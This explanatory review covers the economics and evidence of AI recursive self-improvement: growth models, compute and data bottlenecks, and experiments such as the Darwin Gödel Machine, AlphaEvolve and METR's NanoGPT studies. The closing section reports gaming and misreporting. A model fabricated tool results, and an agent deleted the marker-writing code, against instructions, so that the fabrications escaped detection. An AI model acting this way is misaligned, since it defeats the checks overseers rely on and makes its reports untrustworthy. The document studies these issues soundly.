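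Even if computational efficiency became infinite, AI systems might still be worse than people at some kinds of work. Much recent progress in AI comes from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and Ord doubts that unlimited computation would be enough for tasks without such a check.

The choice of scale matters less for singular growth than for other kinds. Elo ratings can make exponential progress look linear because they are logarithms, but if a quantity rises past every limit by some date, its logarithm does too. Researchers can therefore ask whether growth is singular without first choosing between a scale and its logarithm, though they still have to decide whether the measure covers the abilities they care about.

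### Where the climb would end

Discussions of an intelligence explosion often assume that it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. Ord's list of possible ceilings begins with those limits, but the other five are lower:

- Intelligence has limits even for a perfect reasoner, who would still need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- Resources limit how much thinking can happen. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
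- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may likewise be far worse than some other kind of algorithm using the same computation.
- Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge, especially things that people know but cannot put into words.
- The first AI system in the chain may have flaws that stop the process before any of these limits.

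If the last kind of ceiling applies, explosions that start from different systems could end at different levels. We then couldn't assume that a system that has been through an explosion is close to perfectly rational.

A quantity can rise through most of its orders of magnitude before a ceiling visibly slows it. In the standard S-shaped curve, the growth rate at level A is the original rate multiplied by 1 − A/K, where K is the ceiling. If K is 1,000, the growth rate is 99% of the original at level 10, half at 500 and zero at 1,000.

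Ord combines ceilings with a minimum generation time to sketch how an explosion might go. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the research, the loop shortens and the percentage growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential. Once the loop reaches its minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, the system nears a ceiling and progress levels off.

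The sketch assumes that each cycle of self-improvement improves the system by the same percentage, at least until the ceiling is close. Ord finds this quite plausible but doesn't show that it is likely. The damage could also come before growth becomes super-exponential. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, people would have to absorb a decade's worth of progress every year.

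### Why past growth cannot settle the question

No finite stretch of data can show whether growth is singular, because that depends on the whole future of the curve. Ord's example is a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the capability would rise about 310-fold in a year but still be finite at every later date. A slow stretch can't rule out a singularity either, because growth could later speed up enough to produce one.

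The 1960 population model that Thorstad mentions shows how far a good fit can mislead. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow at a faster percentage rate. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly 2,000 years. Their formula was

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

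and it matched the estimates to within about 7% on average. It reaches infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The paper named Friday 13 November 2026 as the date. When the day arrived, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quoted the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explained that the date was a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The formula was serious, and it held up for about three decades. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the real population began to fall behind it around 1993. For 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the actual number.

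The essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was* assumes that even in ideal conditions a population can't more than double in a generation, a limit much like Ord's minimum generation time. Under the 1960 formula, each doubling takes about half the time left before the date when population becomes infinite. If a generation lasts 25 years, then by the late 1970s the formula already required the population to double in less than a generation. Instead, people had fewer children, and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose argument appears in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, accepts the mathematics but faults von Foerster for treating a passing demographic pattern as a universal law.

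AI researchers have far less than 2,000 years of data, and the quantities they measure are less well defined than a count of people. Small errors also matter a great deal near the threshold. In Moravec's equation, powers of 1 and 1.01 give almost the same curve at first, but only 1.01 leads to infinity in a finite time. Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he recommends also tracking whether those returns are rising or falling, and how quickly and how far the generation time can shrink.

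## Could scarce computing power, data or human judgement hold the loop back?

In the simplest model of self-improvement, AI researchers are the only input, and better algorithms are enough to increase their number. Real research also needs chips, data and human decisions. If the supply of one of these inputs doesn't grow and AI can't replace it, the loop may stall even when r is above 1.

### How a small share of the work limits the whole

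Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 days and the rest still takes ten, so the project takes 10.9 days and goes about nine times faster. Even if the AI worked instantly, the project would still take ten days, so it could never go more than ten times faster.

Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from the Charles Jones of the growth equation, finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on what share of the tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. In the example, the share matters more than the speed. Making the AI another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9, while having it do 95 of the 100 days of work at its old speed raises the speed-up to 16.8.

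*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how, as technology improves, each unit of compute does more research and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. If that share starts at 10% and halves with each generation of AI, the ceiling on the speed-up rises from 10 times to 20, 40 and then 80 times. Human work then slows the process but doesn't permanently cap it. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so this result applies only to the limit from human labour.

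The arithmetic also assumes that the project stays the same. A team with very fast analysts and slow experiments would probably redesign its work to use more analysis and fewer experiments. How serious the bottleneck is depends on how far analysis can replace experiments.

### Can AI labour replace experiments?

Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if it can't. A café short of waiters can install ordering screens, but extra waiters won't help a café that has run out of coffee. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

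In the formula economists commonly use, when inputs are complements, there is a limit to what increasing one alone can achieve. The table shows how much unlimited AI researchers would speed up progress with compute held fixed, assuming that labour and compute start with equal weight and that progress is proportional to research effort.

| σ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
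| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports a ceiling of about 30 times today's pace of progress for the third case. At that pace, two and a half years of work would take a month, so even a process with a firm ceiling could be very disruptive. But the ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ, and few people have tried to measure σ for AI research.

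Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the attempt. They first added compute to Jones's equation and worked out when algorithmic efficiency would grow explosively with the amount of compute fixed:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the simplest model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must be above 1.
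- If σ is below 1, ideas must become *easier* to find as technology advances. A human team of constant size could then set off an explosion by itself, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

For the middle case, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, an article for Epoch AI, that compute has a weight of about two thirds in AI research. They started from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. With a weight of one third for labour, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26%, so r has to exceed 3, or 1 after adjusting for that weight. Their growth figures for OpenAI imply an r of about 0.96, or 0.32 after the adjustment. Their higher estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models also fall below 1 once adjusted.

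To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, covering staff, wages, chip rental prices and research compute. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If compute can do some of the work of staff, companies that keep costs down should have bought far more compute per employee, and they did. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute came with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee. Their estimate of σ is therefore 2.58, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes.

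Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the latest models rather than a certain amount of compute. The latest models have grown so much that the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. The companies still devoted a growing share of spending to compute, which suggests that they couldn't manage with fewer large experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

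The data can't show which of the two versions is right. The second fits better, but partly because of how Whitfill and Wu built the data. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs only 10%.

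The first estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is just below the threshold of 1.

### Cheaper experiments and better choices

Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. The two inputs grow at the same rate, so the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1, whatever the value of σ.

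This reply fails if researchers must always experiment at the size of the latest model. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given result, but a company usually keeps the compute for its largest run the same, or increases it, and gets a better model. Experiments at that scale then take at least as much compute as before, so the same compute budget allows no more of them.

Much therefore depends on what researchers can learn from small runs. If results from runs a thousandth of the size carry over reliably, a company can do 1,000 experiments with the compute of one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu hold this multiple constant, so it has no effect on their condition. AI systems might raise it by becoming better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. They might also design experiments more carefully and choose more promising ones. One such improvement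 would raise the limit set by compute but not remove it, so AI systems would have to keep making more of them.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small runs may miss some of the most valuable discoveries. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by replacing one part of a small modern network at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute it needed to perform as well. Most parts made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate results. Adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test still left the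 total below 100-fold.

They then compared networks of different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. In their experiments it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending that trend to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for balancing network size against the amount of training text multiplies this by 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale multiply it by another 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the balancing rule, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

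These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than the leading models of 2023 had, and a small change in the slope for the LSTM would change the total considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data and tested no methods later than 2023. But they measured the widening gap directly, and it undermines the assumption that an algorithmic gain is the same at every scale.

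For a self-improving system with fixed compute, this could be a serious obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a formula in which

capability = T × (whichever is smaller, A or T)

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 then adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

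Scale also makes past progress harder to measure. Imagine a company that trains ever larger Transformers, all with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network at a time. Its algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs of equal performance, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold. Estimates of r that rely on old reference models may therefore count gains from buying more compute as research progress. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues' work implies progress of only about 1.5-fold a year, the figure behind the lowest value of r for AI companies, 0.4.

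Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large scales, but suggest this is because researchers expected to have more compute every year and so had little incentive to look for algorithms that make the best use of a small run. An AI system with a fixed supply of chips would have that incentive, and academic laboratories already do some such work. This is plausible, but we can't tell from past progress how much such a search would find.

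Small experiments can also reveal a gain that grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues inferred the Transformer's large advantage from networks that were tiny by 2023 standards, by measuring how the gap widened with scale. But they already knew that the Transformer had won. A researcher looking for the next Transformer would have to test many candidates, and Gundlach and colleagues note that some might perform worse than existing designs until trained at scale.

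### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have got most of what they can from theory and historical statistics, and propose experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. If those with small budgets do nearly as well, compute is a weaker bottleneck. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small runs still work in large ones. They also want to measure how much progress comes from better data by varying the data and the algorithms separately.

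The scaling test requires enough compute for a run at the frontier, which few organisations have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper options: companies could run the randomised experiment with AI labour in place of human staff, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Managers' guesses would be rough, but they would be direct estimates of the right quantity, whereas historical prices provide only indirect evidence of it.

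Even with experiments on today's teams, researchers would have to extrapolate a long way to an intelligence explosion, which might multiply research labour by thousands. Jones's equation was written for economies in which inputs grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation sets no firm limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that an enormous workforce would make enormous progress almost at once. In practice, some discoveries can only be made after earlier ones.

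### Data and research judgement

Better algorithms may also be of little use without better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data. But they also cite a 2024 study which concluded that algorithms mostly help models get more out of the data they have. If so, data would be less likely to run short.

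How much a shortage of data would slow the loop depends on the kind of data. Filtering poor text out of a training set probably gives a one-time gain. The exercises that companies use in later training are easier to expand, and Ho and Whitfill suggest that AI systems could check data, write more varied problems and build practice environments. That should work well in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer, but AI systems can't produce clinical trial results unless someone runs the trial.

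The human contribution that people most often expect to remain scarce is "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. The evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which human readers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's ideas, and another that found AI systems weak both in taste and in carrying out the work. They also report a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better AI research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. But choosing well at a given decision point is only part of taste, which also includes noticing that there is a decision to make.

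A METR experiment shows what a shortage of good ideas might look like. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence of how later systems would do. In a METR note giving their own views, Cunningham and Whitfill say that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

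### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

Even where AI research keeps producing improvements, they may all be in the same place. Cunningham and colleagues' "growth spurt" occurs when AI can improve one necessary algorithm but not another. Suppose each uses 50 units of compute and AI repeatedly doubles the efficiency of the second:

| Doublings | First algorithm | Second algorithm | Total compute | Gain in overall efficiency |
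|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 50 | 6.25 | 56.25 | 11% |
| 4 | 50 | 3.13 | 53.13 | 6% |

The AI's work on the second algorithm is just as successful each time, but it benefits the whole system less and less, so less extra capability feeds back into research. A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches its limit. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed.

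Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes little computing power, such as making a finished model run faster. New network designs are harder to check because researchers may have to train a large model to see whether they work. If so, the early gains from automated research would poorly predict later ones, unless AI also learned to improve network designs.

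A similar gap could open between AI research and the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow capabilities used in AI research, so it could speed up while broader ones improve at their old pace. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if each gain in algorithmic efficiency kept bringing a similar benefit outside AI research. If one tenfold gain in efficiency made AI much better at diagnosing patients but the next made it only slightly better, perhaps because medical data is scarce, progress in diagnosis might not accelerate at all.

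Mathematics and programming would probably accelerate along with AI research, since their results are also easy to check. A narrow acceleration could therefore transform several fields and leave others almost untouched. It might also spread to fields where data is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system good only at optimisation might discover a way for AI to learn from very few examples.

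In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI's broad capabilities may be lagging, or firms may be slow to use capabilities that already exist, so the slow economic effects so far can't confirm the split.

### The slower loops through revenue and chips

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of chips, but a more capable AI system earns more money, which can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add two loops that run through revenue to the one that runs through algorithms. In the first, revenue funds more training compute and data, which improve the next model directly. In the second, it funds more compute for experiments and inference, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the strengths of the three loops add up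 to more than 1. With illustrative strengths of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, no loop would be enough alone, but the total would be 1.1.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues study these loops across the whole economy. Research in one sector can help research in another (better software helps to design chips, for example), and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In a simple simulation that follows recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produces a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. As with the 100-day project, the remaining work limits progress less if it keeps shrinking.

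These loops are slower than one that runs only through software, because companies have to build chip factories and power stations, and customers have to adopt AI before it earns revenue. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund most of their spending, so funding depends on expectations as well as results. Spending also can't outgrow the economy for long. An industry that spends 1% of a country's output and triples its spending each year would need 81% after four years, unless output also grew enormously. Shortages of compute are therefore easiest to relieve early, when AI spending is a small part of the economy.

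### Gains lost on the way and gains shared

Bottlenecks can weaken the loop even when they don't stop it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates whether a small gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger or smaller gain in the next generation. He defines a "recursive reproduction number":

reproduction number = potential gain × share that survives ÷ rise in difficulty

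For example, suppose a small advance could make later research 3% more productive, but only half of that benefit reaches the next model because some of the AI's ideas fail their tests and others wait for human review or for chips to run on. If the advance also makes further progress 2% harder, the ratio of benefit to added difficulty is 1.5 to 2, or 0.75, and the effect fades over successive generations. If 80% of the benefit reached the next model, the ratio would be 1.2 and the effect would grow.

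The loop doesn't require full autonomy. A company that reviews and uses its AI's ideas efficiently can keep most of the benefit with many people still involved. An autonomous system may lose most of the benefit if its work often fails its tests. In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff and chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, because they speed up the gains and the growing difficulty equally. Rapid progress is therefore not good evidence that AI is amplifying itself.

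The length of the development cycle also limits the amplification. However fast the research goes, a gain multiplies by the reproduction number at most once per cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a small advantage would take almost two years to double. The number also falls as a research approach nears its limits, so amplification can stop until someone finds a new approach.

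Burtsev extends the model to several companies whose improvements spread through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. If two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and each gains 0.4 from the other, the combined number is 1.1, so the pair amplifies its gains although neither company would do so alone. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute, the spread of improvements mainly affected whether one project could leave the others behind, but in Burtsev's model it can also determine whether progress accelerates at all. His scenarios use assumed values, not measurements of how much companies learn from one another.

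## What have self-improving programs achieved so far?

Burtsev's reproduction number depends on whether one gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger gain in the next generation. Researchers can partly test this, because they have built programs that improve AI software and sometimes their own code. Such a program could change four things:

- its *scaffold*, the code around a fixed model;
- its own *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside the neural network;
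- the low-level code and hardware it runs on, including *kernels*, the small routines that do the arithmetic on a chip;
- the training process of its successor.

A gain in any of these can be valuable, but recursion also requires that it make the next gain easier to find.

### A machine that waits for proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite all of its own software. He named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and a goal in the form of a utility function, which scores outcomes. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber describes how it proceeds:

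1. A component called the proof searcher generates pairs, each made up of a possible proof and a program that would rewrite the software.
2. It continues until it finds a valid proof that the rewrite would increase utility.
3. The machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

*Gödel Machines* (2003) argues that each change the program makes to its own code is the best available overall, because the program must first prove that it would gain nothing by searching longer for an alternative. One improvement could also make the next easier, since a better proof searcher would find later proofs sooner.

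The machine is limited to improvements that it can prove useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding program that receives a new tool for running tests. Even a tool that seems certain to help may confuse the program if it was designed for a different setup, and its effect depends on how the underlying model was trained. A proof would have to cover how a network with billions of weights behaves on tasks that nobody has listed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable version could not be built until language models could act as agents, and the systems that followed dropped the requirement for proof.

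### Agents that edit their own scaffold

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changes. The agent can only change its scaffold, which at first has a tool for running commands and a tool that edits a file by overwriting all of it. Each round works as follows:

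1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scorers that have few offspring.
2. A second model reads the record of a task that the parent attempted and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which creates a child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

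After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One useful change was an editing tool that replaces a chosen passage instead of the whole file. Another made the agent attempt a task several times and had a model pick the best attempt.

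The researchers also ran weaker versions of the system. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a sample of 50 tasks, of which the first agent solved 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

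The second row is the best test of recursion because the first agent makes all the changes in that version. The score still rose from 20% to 39% before levelling off, so most of the gain didn't depend on recursion. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11 points. It also raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 33% to 51%. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the ten-point gap on that benchmark is probably not due to chance.

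This is modest evidence that one gain made the next easier. However, the agents could not change their model or the rule for choosing parents, and a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The best agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent but remained behind the leading commercial ones.

A better scaffold may also matter less once the model improves. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, evolved scaffolds raised the score on Polyglot from 35.6% to 36.8%, but on SWE-bench they raised it from 19% to 59.5%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take both results as signs that the improvements carry over to other models, though the Polyglot gain is very small. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an overview on a personal blog, describes a similar pattern in HarnessX, a 2026 system that rewrites scaffolds. Its gains averaged 14.5% and were largest for the weakest models.

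Gödel Agent, which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Hyperagents let agents edit even the procedure that modifies them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates an agent's value from all its descendants. This measure is closer to what recursive self-improvement requires, because an agent with a mediocre score may still be good at producing better agents.

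### Changing the weights

A program can improve its underlying model by changing the model's weights. The blog overview describes SIA, a 2026 system in which one agent reads the record of each attempt and decides whether to rewrite the scaffold or train the weights. On a Chinese legal classification task, scaffold changes alone levelled off at 50%, and training the weights raised the score to 70%. But the SIA team measured these gains on the tasks the system had trained for, so the result doesn't show that it became better at improving itself.

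Training can also make a model worse. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on introspection in language models, cite research on *model collapse*, in which models trained on text from earlier models can lose some of the variety in the original data with each generation. Even a small share of such text can cause harm. Self-correction often stops helping quickly too. In one system they cite, a model that repeatedly criticised and revised its own answers stopped improving after a few rounds.

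### Faster code for the chips

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google published in June 2025, uses the company's Gemini models and an evolutionary search to develop programs. According to *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), it made an important kernel for training Gemini 23% faster and found a better scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power.

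Here the loop is closed, because a Gemini-based agent made Gemini cheaper to train. But the feedback is probably weak. If the kernel took up 5% of training time, for example, the 23% speed-up would shorten the whole run by just under 1%. The next model could then train for about 1% longer on the same budget. That would hardly improve its programming, and the easiest improvements to that kernel would already have been made. These figures each measure a single gain, so they can't show whether later gains came more easily.

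Other improvements to low-level code don't benefit the system that found them. In January 2026, a method called TTT-Discover beat the best human versions of a kernel used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, by more than 15%. That result may help biologists.

### Improving the training of small models

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran *autoresearch*, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code for a small language model. After each edit, the agent trains the model for about five minutes on one chip. It keeps the edit if the model then predicts text better and otherwise undoes it.

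Over about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the time needed to reach the level of GPT-2 by about 11%. According to the blog overview, the gains also held for a model twice as deep. Many of the successful edits adjusted existing settings, and some only changed the random starting point, where a gain is more likely to be luck than progress. Cunningham and Shetty quote Karpathy as saying that the changes were "real" and that he had not found them by hand, but that the work was "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)". He also found the agents "cagey" on open-ended ideas.

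The agent was no better at research after these two days, because it had improved a different model. That model was the size of GPT-2, far too weak to take over the agent's job. The experiment shows that an agent can do one part of the work in a self-improvement loop.

The NanoGPT competition allows a comparison between AI agents and people. In an April 2026 note, METR (2026) classified all 77 records that contestants had set since May 2024, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. AI agents shared credit with people for four recent records. One agent, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR judged all four contributions to be fairly shallow. By contrast, a human contestant invented Muon, an improved method for adjusting the weights, which cut the time by 21% and was later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But four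 records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and METR notes that the four look much like a random sample of recent human records.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a way to compare how much research progress agents and people make with the same budget. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which the two make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

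METR first estimated the human cost of speedups. Two leading NanoGPT contestants estimated that six of their records, worth 9.8% in total, had taken about 142 hours. From this and other evidence, METR settled on 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed, which at $150 an hour gives its figure of about $2,500. The cost per 1% stayed roughly constant while training time halved, so human ideas were not getting noticeably harder to find. In Jones's equation, β was close to 0, though METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

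METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and started them all from record 78, a training time of about 86 seconds. The agents had 32 GPUs (the chips used for AI) and could run experiments in parallel. Because training times vary from run to run, METR later re-ran every apparent improvement more than 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, and the best gains were about 1.5% from Opus 4.8 and 1% from GPT-5.5. One or two typical human contributions would match those gains.

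The horizons depend heavily on the estimated human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR probably underestimated the cost of the human contestants' work, because it left out much of the earlier research and informal discussion they drew on. Its agents may also have wasted money, since experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs. METR thinks a more efficient setup would lower the cost of the gains but probably wouldn't make them larger. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, most of them variations on the same few settings. The competition's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but he praised one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading data.

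As in Karpathy's experiment, the agents improved a small model, and those gains couldn't help the agents. But the study also measures how much a better model adds as a researcher, which the self-improvement loop depends on. The newer models found real improvements where two older ones found none. People still did much of the work of building the newer models, so the comparison doesn't show that the loop can run by itself.

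### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty explain this pattern with a tree full of apples. Each apple is a possible improvement, and an agent is a cheap robot that picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches. People pick more slowly and can reach every branch. Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A the money spent on humans and on the agent, and r_H and r_A the speed at which each finds apples. Then

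share of apples left = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both the agent and people can reach, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach. Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as people do (λ = 0.3, r_A = 1, r_H = 0.1).

| Budget | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by people alone |
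|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% |
| 3 | 29% | 26% |
| 4 | 29% | 33% |
| 10 | 30% | 63% |

The agent is ahead at first but falls behind at a budget of about 3.4, its expenditure horizon in this example. A second agent would not help much, because it would search the same low branches. The best plan here is to spend the first 1.35 units on the agent and the rest on people. Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents in early 2026 could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-studied problem before they slowed down.

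In many models of self-improvement, better AI speeds up research permanently. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents brings a single jump in progress, which ends because the agents lack the skill to go further. Progress then returns to the human pace until a more capable generation arrives.

METR's results only partly support the model. The older agents stopped early, as it predicts. The newer ones kept gaining roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, well into the thousands of dollars, so they slowed down without reaching a firm limit. The model also leaves out improvements that people and AI may find together but that neither would find alone, and it assumes that finding one improvement never reveals another.

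To model recursion, Cunningham and Shetty let the robot grow taller by eating the apples. Its growth sustains itself only if there are enough apples just above its current reach. Suppose each further centimetre contains two apples, and each apple adds 0.6 centimetres to the robot's reach. Each centimetre of growth then leads to another 1.2, and the robot keeps growing. If each apple adds only 0.4 centimetres, each centimetre leads to only 0.8, and growth fades unless people pick more apples for the robot. For AI progress to sustain itself in this way, each doubling of METR's time horizon would have to bring more than one doubling in the next generation.

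Existing experiments mostly count the improvements an agent can make today. For leading AI systems, researchers would also need to know how many improvements are still slightly too hard for the agent, and how much each would add to the next agent's ability.

### When the score is wrong

All these systems need a way to tell whether a change is an improvement, and agents sometimes raise their score without improving. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes made up the results of tools it had not run. To detect this, the researchers' software added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers also appeared in the model's ordinary text, it was imitating a tool.

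One agent got a perfect score after two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers. It still invented results, but the check could no longer detect them. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and such gaming was more common when the code was visible.

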